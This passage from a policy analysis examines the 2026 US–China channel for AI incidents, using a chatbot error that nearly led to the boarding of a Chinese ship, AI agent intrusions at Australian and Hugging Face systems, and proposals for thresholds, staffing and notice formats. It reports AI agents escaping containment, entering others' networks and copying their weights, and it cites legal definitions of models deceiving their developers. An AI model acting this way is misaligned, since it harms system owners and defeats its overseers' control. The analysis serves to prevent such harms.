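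Once the team had searched the hold and found no nuclear parts, American officials would have had to send a second message explaining that a chatbot had got the cargo wrong. Many Chinese would probably have found that no easier to believe than the outdated maps that Washington blamed for the Belgrade bombing. Some were sceptical in September even though the boarding never took place. 环球时报's *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), from the Chinese-language edition of Global Times, reported that social media users accused the American military of blaming AI for its own old failings. They cited the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion and the mistaken bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan. The objection is reasonable, because a person decided to trust the chatbot's answer and several more acted on it.

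The analyst's chatbot transcript would have been the best proof that the mistake was honest. But it presumably contained some of the intercepted intelligence, so Washington would have been reluctant to show it to Beijing.

### After the error was found

When officials found the error, the danger had passed and nobody had been hurt. The crew may never have known that they were nearly boarded. Washington then had time to prepare a message to Beijing, but neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive mentions one at any stage.

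Officials might have preferred silence because notifying Beijing voluntarily would have meant admitting that the United States was spying on a Chinese ship's cargo and had nearly sent armed men aboard by mistake. Beijing could have published the admission, used it in the next trade negotiation or demanded an apology. No existing US–China arrangement required Washington to say anything.

But the case for telling Beijing is stronger than it looks. At least four people discussed the episode with reporters, so it became public anyway, at a time Washington didn't choose. An early account could have explained how officials caught the error and what they had changed to prevent another. It would also have given Beijing some reason to believe an American officer who later reported a similar mistake during a crisis. Still, it's hard to imagine an American official sending that account unless China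 had already promised to do the same.

### Whether the near-boarding would count

The near-boarding of the ship is a hard case for any channel that covers incidents involving a country's "models". It probably doesn't qualify if the channel covers only cases in which a model itself does something dangerous, such as breaking into a network or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot answered a question wrongly, which happens every day, and the answer was dangerous because an analyst put it into an official report during a war.

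On a broader reading, an incident involves a model whenever the model's output helps cause it. The near-boarding would then count, though officials would still have to decide whose model it was. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, and 环球时报 reports that people who know these systems suspect it was a commercial model under another name. Either way, it seems better to attribute the model to the country whose officers used it than to the country whose engineers built it, because those officers would know what had gone wrong.

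The definitions discussed earlier don't settle the matter. Under the OECD's terms, the episode was a near miss and therefore a hazard, perhaps a serious one. Elmgren and Koh require an event that demands an urgent, large-scale response, and this one stopped being urgent when officials called off the operation. Gomez and Machado exclude military use altogether. A civilian agency running the channel might not have heard about the error, because military officials found and corrected it themselves. A threshold based on consequences would catch this case more reliably than one based on what the model did. One such threshold is whether an AI error had led one country's forces to prepare to act against the other's people or property.

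### The Australian and Hugging Face intrusions

In two other incidents of 2026, AI systems entered computers that belonged to somebody else, which is closer to what people usually mean by an AI incident. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. Australia is a US ally, and its intelligence and cyber agencies work closely with their American counterparts, so its officials had people to call and little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the intrusion.

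Officials in Beijing would have had more reason for suspicion if the model had entered China's National Bureau of Statistics. China treats important unpublished economic figures as state secrets, and in 2011 its courts sent officials to prison for leaking them. Investigators would have traced the intrusion to a company that doesn't offer services in China and won a Pentagon contract in 2025. They would have wanted to know who gave the model its task, which files it read and where the copies were. The 2015 cyber hotline was meant for such questions, but the dialogue behind it seems to have lapsed after 2017.

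The American government might not have known the answers either. A company's engineers would have had them, and someone would have had to pass them to Washington first. An Australian official could probably accept a message from OpenAI that a test had gone wrong, but a Chinese official would want Washington to confirm it and might still doubt it.

American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese model in the US Census Bureau's computers. They already accuse Chinese state hackers of hiding in American infrastructure, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. Many leading Chinese models also have published weights, so a user in Brazil or Ohio could be running the intruding model, and its Chinese developer might have no logs and no way to switch it off. This is less of a problem with OpenAI's most powerful models, which people mostly use through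 the company's own service. American officials would first ask Beijing whether anyone in China was running the model, and Beijing might not know.

In July, by Lim and Kok's account, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. Both companies are American, so neither had to persuade a foreign government that the attack was an accident. The incident would have been harder to handle if the agents had attacked ModelScope, a similar Chinese platform run by Alibaba. Hundreds of agents working together look like a well-funded operation, which defenders often take as a sign of state involvement. Before officials could arrange a call, the defenders might have blocked large parts of the American internet, or China's own hackers might have begun to respond.

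Even the actual attack would have given Beijing a fair reason to ask whether any model files on Hugging Face had been altered. Chinese developers publish many of their models there, and people around the world download them. An agent that altered one of those files could harm users in both countries. A short notice listing the affected files, or confirming that there were none, would have been useful to China without revealing military secrets.

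### Who noticed first

The victim of a network intrusion can often find evidence on its own machines. Australian or Chinese investigators could check OpenAI's account against their own logs, much as Swedish laboratories could check what Moscow said about Chernobyl against their own measurements. A company or government that expects the victim to find out has less to gain by keeping quiet.

In the cargo ship incident, only the Americans had evidence of the error. They caught it themselves when aircraft were already in the air, and it became public months later. A Chinese crew might have noticed the planes, but couldn't have learned from them that a chatbot had misread a manifest. Beijing may have had other sources, but it has given no public sign that it knew before CNN's report.

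Sometimes only the developer can detect an incident. Schuler reports that in September Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who was using its Claude models to collect information on American naval forces. The user had gathered identifiers for ships and aircraft, listed websites that exposed naval movements and looked for weaknesses in ships' communications equipment. The sailors could not have seen this from their ships, but Anthropic could because the user was working through its service. It would probably have seen nothing if the user had run a model with published weights on a private computer.

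If the target had been the Chinese navy, Anthropic would have had no obvious office in Beijing to call. It could have closed the account and told the US government, whose officials would then have had to decide whether to warn a rival that someone was tracking its warships, and an American admiral might well have argued against doing so.

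## The AI incident channel agreed in 2026

Two days after CNN reported the near-boarding of the Chinese cargo ship, American officials met Chinese trade negotiators in Manhattan and proposed that the two governments warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. By the end of that week, both governments had announced that they would set up a channel. Each has published one sentence about it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has supplied most of the other details in speeches and interviews.

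### From Beijing to New York

The AI talks restarted with Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026, the first by an American president since his own in 2017. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the two countries' rivalry over technology. On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he said the "two leading AI powers" needed to promote the technology and improve its governance together. He did not mention accidents or an emergency line.

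Diplomats and technology officials handled the Geneva talks of 2024, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai written around the time of the May summit. Citing Reuters, the analysis reported that trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues on both sides because they met often and had a fairly stable way of communicating. It predicted that the talks would therefore lean towards trade questions, including export controls.

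By July, the two governments planned to discuss AI when Xi came to Washington. Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda. Chinese state media and commentators suspected that Washington was asking for talks because it feared losing the AI race. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. Chinese officials had also been suspicious of American motives in 2024, but the new suspicion made it easier to agree to talks, because a government that thinks its rival is asking out of weakness can accept without seeming to give way.

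The American request became more specific in September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that Washington intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents. Washington also wanted laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters on September 20. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. He presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, so Fudan's prediction was wrong on that point, at least by Washington's account.

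Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), while Li called it "not bad". The Chinese summary, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned AI only in one short sentence at the end and left out the American proposal. Stanciuc wrote that, as of September 21, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. The two sides had agreed to meet again about AI but had set no date, place or format.

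### Two texts for one agreement

Xi was in the United States from September 23 to 25. The White House posted its account of the results, The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on the last evening, and China's Foreign Ministry published a list of eight outcomes the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI in full. They differ as follows:

| | White House, September 25 | Chinese list, September 26 |
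|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
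| Channel | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes | Absent |

The wording is so similar that the negotiators probably agreed on one English text, and each government then inserted its own name for the technology. The channel and the dialogue appear together as the seventh item in the numbered list on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website, between cooperation on drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

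The dispute over the name could cause trouble. On September 29, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In official American usage, SI therefore means AI, and the two versions cover the same events. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who took the word in that sense could decide that an ordinary chatbot's mistake, such as the one about the Chinese ship, was not an SI incident. China's list doesn't confirm that Beijing agreed to the American term, and Chinese officials have kept saying AI.

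Both texts differ more from what Bessent proposed on September 20 than from each other. He had asked for incident notification, with national security events as the threshold. The published agreement provides only for a channel, with no promise to use it and no threshold. Negotiators may have put these terms in a document that neither government has released. Or Beijing may have accepted a channel but refused a duty to report. That would fit its earlier choices, since the 2015 annex on military crisis calls also left both sides free to decline.

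Bessent's later remarks don't settle whether the two governments must warn each other of incidents or only have a way to do so. In November he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. According to EconoTimes, he wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident.

### What the two governments have left out

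Berkowitz noted on September 26 that it was unclear what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel, or what kinds of notices each side would give. Officials have added little since:

| Question | What officials have said | What they have not said |
|---|---|---|
| Who staffs it? | Nothing | Which agency answers at each end, and whether anyone is on duty at night |
| What triggers it? | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" in September; "serious incidents" involving a country's own models in November | What counts as serious, who decides, and whether near misses and military errors count |
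| How fast? | Warnings should be prompt | Any deadline, or when the clock starts |
| In what form? | The channel will be direct | Whether it carries calls, written messages or a standard form, and in which language |
| What must the receiver do? | Nothing | Whether it must confirm receipt, reply or keep the contents secret |

The US–Soviet hotline agreement of 1963 didn't define an emergency either, so the AI channel could work without a defined trigger. But the 1963 agreement specified the equipment and the route in detail, so operators could start testing the line without deciding what it was for. The 2026 texts give engineers and duty officers no comparable detail.

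The lack of rules after ten weeks is normal for these two governments. The leaders' line took about six months to get from Clinton's announcement to a signed agreement, and officials needed about nine months to settle the procedures of the 2015 cyber hotline. At a similar pace, the AI channel would get its rules in the first half of 2027, though AI agents may cause an incident before then.

To see what the gaps would mean in practice, suppose that on a Saturday night engineers at a company in Hangzhou find that one of their agents has been inside a Texas water utility's control system all afternoon. They stop the agent and tell a Chinese regulator. The official who takes the call must find out which Chinese office runs the channel, and then whether the intrusion is serious enough to report even though the water is still clean. If it is, someone has to approve a message that names a Chinese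 company and a Chinese model. In Washington, the message might sit unread until Monday. Whoever reads it would have to find the utility, ask its staff to check the pumps, and decide whether to write back.

Bessent's phrase about each country's own models makes sense for warnings, because the developer's government is best placed to explain what a model was doing. But the victim often notices first. The utility in Texas might spot the intruder hours before anyone in Hangzhou did, and American officials would then want to ask Beijing about it. It isn't clear from Bessent's description whether they could use the channel to ask questions, or whether anyone in Beijing would have to answer.

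### Why the trade negotiators are in charge

Bessent leads for the United States. He says Trump directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He Lifeng, who led the Chinese delegation in New York, appears to lead for China, with support from the Ministry of Commerce. Global Times reported that the ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, said on September 24 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the mechanism for economic and trade consultations, at its eighth round, and that follow-up work would continue under that mechanism. The ministry apparently didn't count the Geneva talks, which the Foreign Ministry had led. Beijing hasn't publicly named anyone to run the channel, and its negotiators may not be the people who answer it.

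This arrangement has advantages. He Lifeng is a vice-premier and a Politburo member, so he can take a question to Xi far more easily than Yang Tao, the department head who led China's side in Geneva. He and Bessent have also met repeatedly since May 2025, during a trade war in which each country was threatening the other's industries. Beijing has often cut off military contacts to punish Washington, but it wants lower tariffs, so it has more to lose by walking away from the trade talks. A channel attached to those talks may therefore survive disputes in which Beijing would cut off military contacts.

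The drawback is that AI safety then depends on the state of trade. The September agreement extended the two governments' trade truce, until January 2027 according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for AI warnings will also be announcing tariffs. Either side could also treat progress on the channel as a concession and ask for something in return. The American and Soviet navies largely avoided this after 1972 by leaving complaints about collisions to naval officers.

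Expertise is also a problem. The Treasury oversees the cyber security of American banks, so it would hear early about an uncontrolled AI agent in the financial system. But it doesn't test advanced models, and it has no special knowledge of power grids, hospitals or missile warning. The Commerce and Homeland Security departments, the FBI and the intelligence agencies know more about most of the cases discussed so far. He Lifeng's officials are no better placed, because the Cyberspace Administration and the police handle such matters in China. Each message would have to pass from the experts who understand the incident to the officials who manage the relationship, then to their counterparts in the other country, and from them to their own experts.

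The Treasury also administers American financial sanctions, and in January 2025 it sanctioned a Chinese company that it linked to the Salt Typhoon intrusions. An official in Beijing drafting a notice about a Chinese developer's runaway agent would have to consider that the Treasury could use the notice as evidence in a sanctions case against that developer. A promise to keep such notices out of sanctions decisions would ease this worry, but neither government has mentioned one, and American lawyers and members of Congress might object.

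### What each government wants from it

Bessent has given two reasons for the channel. In New York he spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two largest AI powers. On November 10 he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of them. His second reason is close to what the Biden administration wanted from the Geneva talks.

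He ruled out anything larger and told the same audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences on AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes a blunter warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios added that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" for the technology.

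Beijing says it wants more or less global governance of AI. In Geneva it wanted the United Nations to take the lead, and in July 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation and offered to host it in Shanghai. A two-country line advances neither goal, and could suggest that Washington and Beijing mean to manage AI between themselves. Chinese officials have addressed this by describing the talks as benefiting everyone. Guo said in May that cooperation would help the "common welfare of the international community". The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing described the dialogue in those terms on September 28.

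Beijing probably also values the recognition. The first of the eight outcomes in September was a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, which presents China as an equal. An AI channel between the two capitals supports this image. Bessent ranks the two countries when he speaks of the "No. 1 and the No. 2" AI powers, but Beijing would still rather be recognized as second than be treated as one of the countries that Washington lectures.

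The two governments could agree on a channel because it doesn't require them to settle their disagreement about rules. This also explains Trump's seemingly contradictory position. In September he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, BigGo Finance reported that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Yet at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that same day, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A line between two offices is about as minimal as a guardrail can be, because it doesn't require any American company to change a product. A duty to notify would be harder for him to accept, because companies would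 then have to tell the government about their failures.

### Chips and copied models

The dispute over chips that dominated the Geneva talks remains unresolved. Greer kept export controls out of the New York talks, as the Biden administration had done in Geneva in 2024, but this time Beijing agreed to a channel anyway, most likely because it gained something on trade. The September outcomes included an arrangement for mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade and an extension of earlier trade deals, whereas in Geneva neither side had offered anything the other wanted. Recent incidents may also have helped, because after a year in which AI agents broke into other people's computers, a Chinese official would find it harder to call runaway AI an academic worry.

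Washington tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China again just before the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance reported, but the meeting still went ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, along with unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. So far, the two governments have kept the channel separate from their dispute over chips. This was easier in November than it may be later, because Beijing couldn't suspend a channel that didn't yet exist.

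The dispute over copying is closer to the channel's subject. Less than two weeks before the New York talks, American agencies accused six Chinese firms of extracting the output of American models. Intellectual property had been on the planned agenda since July, but neither government's September text mentions it. American officials might be tempted to use the new line to complain the next time they catch a Chinese firm doing this. They would have no basis for it on Bessent's wording, since the channel is for warnings about what one's own models have done, and copying is something people do to a model. It would be wise to keep such complaints off the line in any case, because the 2015 cyber hotline seems to have gone unused once most of the cases worth discussing were accusations against the other government.

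### After Shenzhen

On November 12, seven weeks after the September summit, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development. Two days earlier, Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

The meeting produced little on the subject that both sides have confirmed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's general remarks on AI risk and an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. It doesn't mention the incident channel, a session of the AI dialogue, the phrase "minimum guardrails", or the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described the next day. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence with great interest, but without going into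 what the word meant.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised. The English-language press seems not to have reported a separate session by the end of the month. The two militaries held talks on crisis communication and on maritime safety that month, and officials publicised both, so the silence about an AI session is some evidence that there wasn't one. But experts may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The White House's wording, "by November", gives it wide latitude over what to count.

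There is also no public sign that anyone has sent a message over the channel, even as a test. The Pentagon announced Robert Gates's first call on the Defense Telephone Link in 2008, and the current administration, which eagerly publicizes its dealings with Xi, would probably have announced a first call too.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit, which Trump will host at his golf resort near Miami on December 14 and 15. In September, he and Xi said they intended to attend each other's summits, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Trump has since attended Xi's summit in Shenzhen, and if Xi attends the G20, the two will meet for the fourth time this year. The G20 is unlikely to make progress on AI incidents, because Stan reports that the United States has asked members not to govern the technology. News about the channel would more likely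 come from a private meeting between Trump and Xi, or from Bessent and He Lifeng, who will also have a trade truce to discuss.

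## Proposals for how AI incident notification should work

Neither government has published rules for the channel, so most ideas about how it could work come from outside experts. Many of them meet in *Track 2 dialogues*, unofficial talks between specialists from two countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. Brookings and Tsinghua CISS started one on AI and national security in October 2019 and have held 14 rounds, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

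AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported that two members of the dialogue published proposals shortly before Xi's visit in September. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed similar red lines and a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that one country's defensive AI might react automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

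Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, worries more about third parties. In its *AI risks from non-state actors*, he describes a group that attacks one country and frames the other for it. A hotline would give the accused government a chance to answer in time. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and later developing them into a fuller crisis mechanism. In 2024, Ruhl proposed something more formal, an AI version of the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents.

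Few of these experts expect arms control soon. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the September agreement as a confidence-building measure because it doesn't restrain either country's AI or provide for verification or enforcement. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at a Brookings panel in October whether arms control was a suitable framework, and answered, "The short answer is no."

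The R Street Institute accepts crisis channels but warns that talks could drift towards enforceable limits on American companies. Some people hope for such limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials in the second stage of a plan that later includes a ban on training above a set threshold. But opening a line doesn't commit either country to the next stage. Washington and Moscow had a hotline for nine years before they agreed to any limits on long-range missiles, which took separate negotiations.

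The most concrete suggestions about forms and deadlines come from a proposal for domestic reporting, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). The proposals compare as follows:

| Choice | What the proposals suggest |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Urgent, large-scale danger to life or property (Elmgren and Koh); a broad list that includes unexpected model behaviour (Xiao); limited sharing that grows over time (Chan) |
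| Sender and receiver | Civilian agencies (Elmgren and Koh); the two militaries (Jiang); contact points in several agencies (Xiao) |
| Deadline | No figure from Ruhl, Chan or Xiao; one to 24 hours in the American nuclear rules that the domestic proposal cites |
| Contents | Technical facts without blame (Elmgren and Koh); whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation (Jiang) |
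| Authentication | No method from Ruhl, Chan or Xiao |
| Follow-up | Joint review of each incident (Godek and Elmgren); regular exchanges between emergencies (Chan) |

### Making the six choices

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Chan's proposal at the October panel, "selective sharing", would put this problem off by having the governments begin with limited information about worrying incidents, including some that are already public. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Hass and Chan suggest that the governments could share details of attempted misuse, such as prompts, patterns of behaviour and the attackers' suspected aims.

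Selective sharing would be easy to start, but governments would probably choose to share incidents that embarrass somebody else. Washington and Beijing could discuss a criminal's misuse of a chatbot as comfortably as Clinton and Jiang discussed India's nuclear tests in 1998.

Xiao's list, by contrast, is too broad. It covers major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by the most advanced models, serious AI-enabled cyber events, failures affecting critical infrastructure, and AI vulnerabilities. Advanced models often behave unexpectedly, so a requirement to report every case would overwhelm the duty officer. The list makes more sense as an agenda for regular meetings.

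Chinese state television suggested a different test around the start of September, saying that talks should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments define that phrase, mainly so that they can decide when to slow AI development. A narrow definition would also keep complaints about copied models out of the notification channel.

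The best threshold would probably be modeled on the International Health Regulations. A short list of events would always require a notice, and any other event would require one only if its consequences were serious enough. The list could include an AI agent active in the other country's power, water or financial systems, and an AI error that has caused armed forces to move, since both are serious whatever the cause.

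Ruhl would go further and have each government announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems in advance. These announcements would resemble the notices of missile launches, except that satellites can't show what a data centre is training. When Ruhl wrote, an executive order required American companies to tell their own government about large training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

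People disagree about whether to use a civilian or a military line partly because they think of different incidents first. Cyber defenders should hear about an AI agent in a water plant, and military officers should hear about a false missile warning. But with two lines, a notice could go to the wrong one, so a single duty desk that accepts every notice and passes it on seems safer.

Staffing that desk would be difficult. Asia Society finds that neither government has an institution that combines skill in testing models with the authority to act. In Washington, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing advanced models, but it can't control their release. Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate them. The desk would therefore need an engineer on call and an official authorized to send a message. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing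 for Brookings, similarly want the delegations to the AI talks to include both senior officials and technical experts.

The American nuclear regulator gives plants between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, and expects continuous updates while the emergency lasts. Governments will need some extra time to approve a message to a rival. The start of the reporting period matters even more than its length. The health regulations reward slow assessment. To avoid this, an AI rule should start the period when a government first has good reason to think that an agent is active in the other country.

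A receiver also has to know that a notice is real. AI can imitate an official's voice and writing style, and a hacker who forged a convincing notice might persuade a utility to switch off its defences. A digital signature would prevent most forgeries. The sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver checks the code with a matching key the two governments exchanged in person. If anyone changes a word, the check fails. The signature proves who sent the message but not that it is true, and thieves can steal keys, so the receiver should also call the sender on a number it already has.

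Frequent tests of a crisis channel would reveal an expired key or an unstaffed desk before an emergency did. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, also runs CATALINK, a project to build a crisis communications system that keeps working when ordinary networks fail.

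Past incidents would provide good practice. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and take their questions. The two sides could then draft the notice Washington would have sent if the victim had been Chinese, and each could learn which parts the other finds useless or suspicious. Qi Haotian, a Chinese member of the Track 2 dialogue, recommends joint discussions of scenarios in that dialogue as an early step.

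### A notice about a runaway agent

Consider again the Hangzhou company whose agent got into a Texas water utility. Suppose that the agent entered at 06:10 UTC on a Saturday and the company's engineers noticed it at 14:05. At 15:40, which is Saturday morning in Texas, Beijing could send a notice like this invented one:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Type | First notice, urgent. Please confirm receipt by 16:00 UTC. |
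| Event | An AI agent belonging to a company in Hangzhou entered the control network of a water utility in Texas without permission. |
| Times (UTC) | Entry 06:10. Discovery 14:05. Shutdown 14:20. |
| Known actions | The agent read pump schedules and created two user accounts. The company's records show no change to pumps or chemical dosing. The utility should verify this. |
| Present danger | The company has stopped the agent but has not ruled out other copies. |
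| Urgent steps | Check chemical dosing by hand. Disable both accounts. Block the addresses in the annex. |
| Means of checking | The annex gives the account names, the addresses and the time of each login, with a digital fingerprint of the full activity log. |
| Cause | Under investigation. The company says it had told the agent to test software on a simulated network. The sender knows of no order to enter the utility. |
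| Next message | 17:40 UTC, or immediately if the agent becomes active again. |
| Contact | The duty engineer and an interpreter, on the number already exchanged. |
| Signature | A code that the receiver can check with the sender's public key. |

The notice lists the urgent steps before the cause because the utility can act on them without believing Beijing's explanation. It has far fewer fields than the 29-criteria form that Perset and colleagues designed for comparing harms. Under the domestic proposal, companies would report much the same core information: what led up to the incident, its effects and their response.

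The notice leaves out the model's name, its design and how it escaped. OpenAI was similarly selective about the Australian intrusion. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said the intrusion happened during an internal exercise and that the company had found no evidence that individual patients' records were accessed. An Australian official could act on that information without knowing how the model worked.

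A government that includes real attack code in the annex should expect some defenders' AI tools to reject it. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it tried to have AI models analyse the attackers' commands, but guardrails on the first hosted models blocked the material, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai eventually helped to contain the agent. Those who might receive a notice should therefore find a tool that can analyse such code before they need it.

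### How a government would learn of an incident

Beijing could send that notice only if the company called a regulator on a Saturday night. Several laws now require companies to report AI or cyber incidents, but on very different timetables:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
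| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national regulators | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, 15 for most other cases |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, 15 for most other harm |
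| China's cyber-incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Network operators, to regulators or the police | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most other operators |

California's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model, but only if it kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An American AI agent that got into a Chinese water plant's systems and hurt nobody could fall outside both categories. Even if the company had to report the incident, California's officials may forward the report to the federal government but don't have to. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline but largely follows California's definitions.

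Europe's code of practice is better suited to a runaway agent, since it counts a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems as a security breach. But the reports go to Brussels, which isn't part of the US–China channel. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting under that article as an early warning of harmful patterns and a way of holding providers accountable. Regulators can use a two-week-old report for both purposes, but it is of little use to a duty officer.

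China's rules are by far the fastest. For the worst incidents, a provincial regulator has one more hour to inform Beijing, so a report from an ordinary company should arrive there within about five hours. However, the rules grade incidents by damage such as lost service or leaked data, and they mainly address operators whose own networks were harmed. The Hangzhou company's network is working normally, so the company might not have to report that its agent is inside another organization's network.

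Under these rules, if an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese utility, Beijing could know within hours, while the American developer might have 15 days to tell California and no duty to tell Washington. Chinese officials could then ask their American counterparts about an intrusion they had never heard of, and an honest "we don't know" would look like evasion.

Voluntary reporting fills some of this gap. CNAS writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. But a company chooses when to disclose an incident, usually after its own investigation. The federal testing framework of June 2026 deals mainly with models before release, and Asia Society describes it as voluntary too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lets developers share information about threats and weaknesses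 with one another but takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to NIST workshop slides. Harjani told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system was missing the private sector.

The simplest remedy would be to require developers to call a federal office within a few hours of finding their AI agent in a foreign network, even if it has done no harm. The domestic proposal would give each company and the responsible agency a named contact, with a phone line open around the clock. China would need a matching rule for Chinese AI agents abroad. Outside audits could catch some incidents that companies miss or hide. The Center for American Progress notes that Illinois will require such audits for the most advanced models from January 2028.

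### Making an accident believable

The American officials who read Beijing's notice still have to decide whether to believe it. In a hypothetical case, they put the chance of an accident at 70% before the notice arrives. They also think Beijing would say "accident" 90% of the time if it were true, and 60% of the time if the intrusion were deliberate. The notice should then raise their estimate only to about 78%, so a statement without supporting evidence may do little to persuade them.

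Imagine 100 such intrusions. Seventy are accidents, and Beijing says so in 63 of them. Thirty are deliberate, and Beijing calls 18 of those accidents too. The Americans therefore hear "accident" 81 times, and it is true 63 times. Written as a formula, with each starting belief multiplied by the chance of the statement, the result is

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.63 / 0.81, or about 78%.

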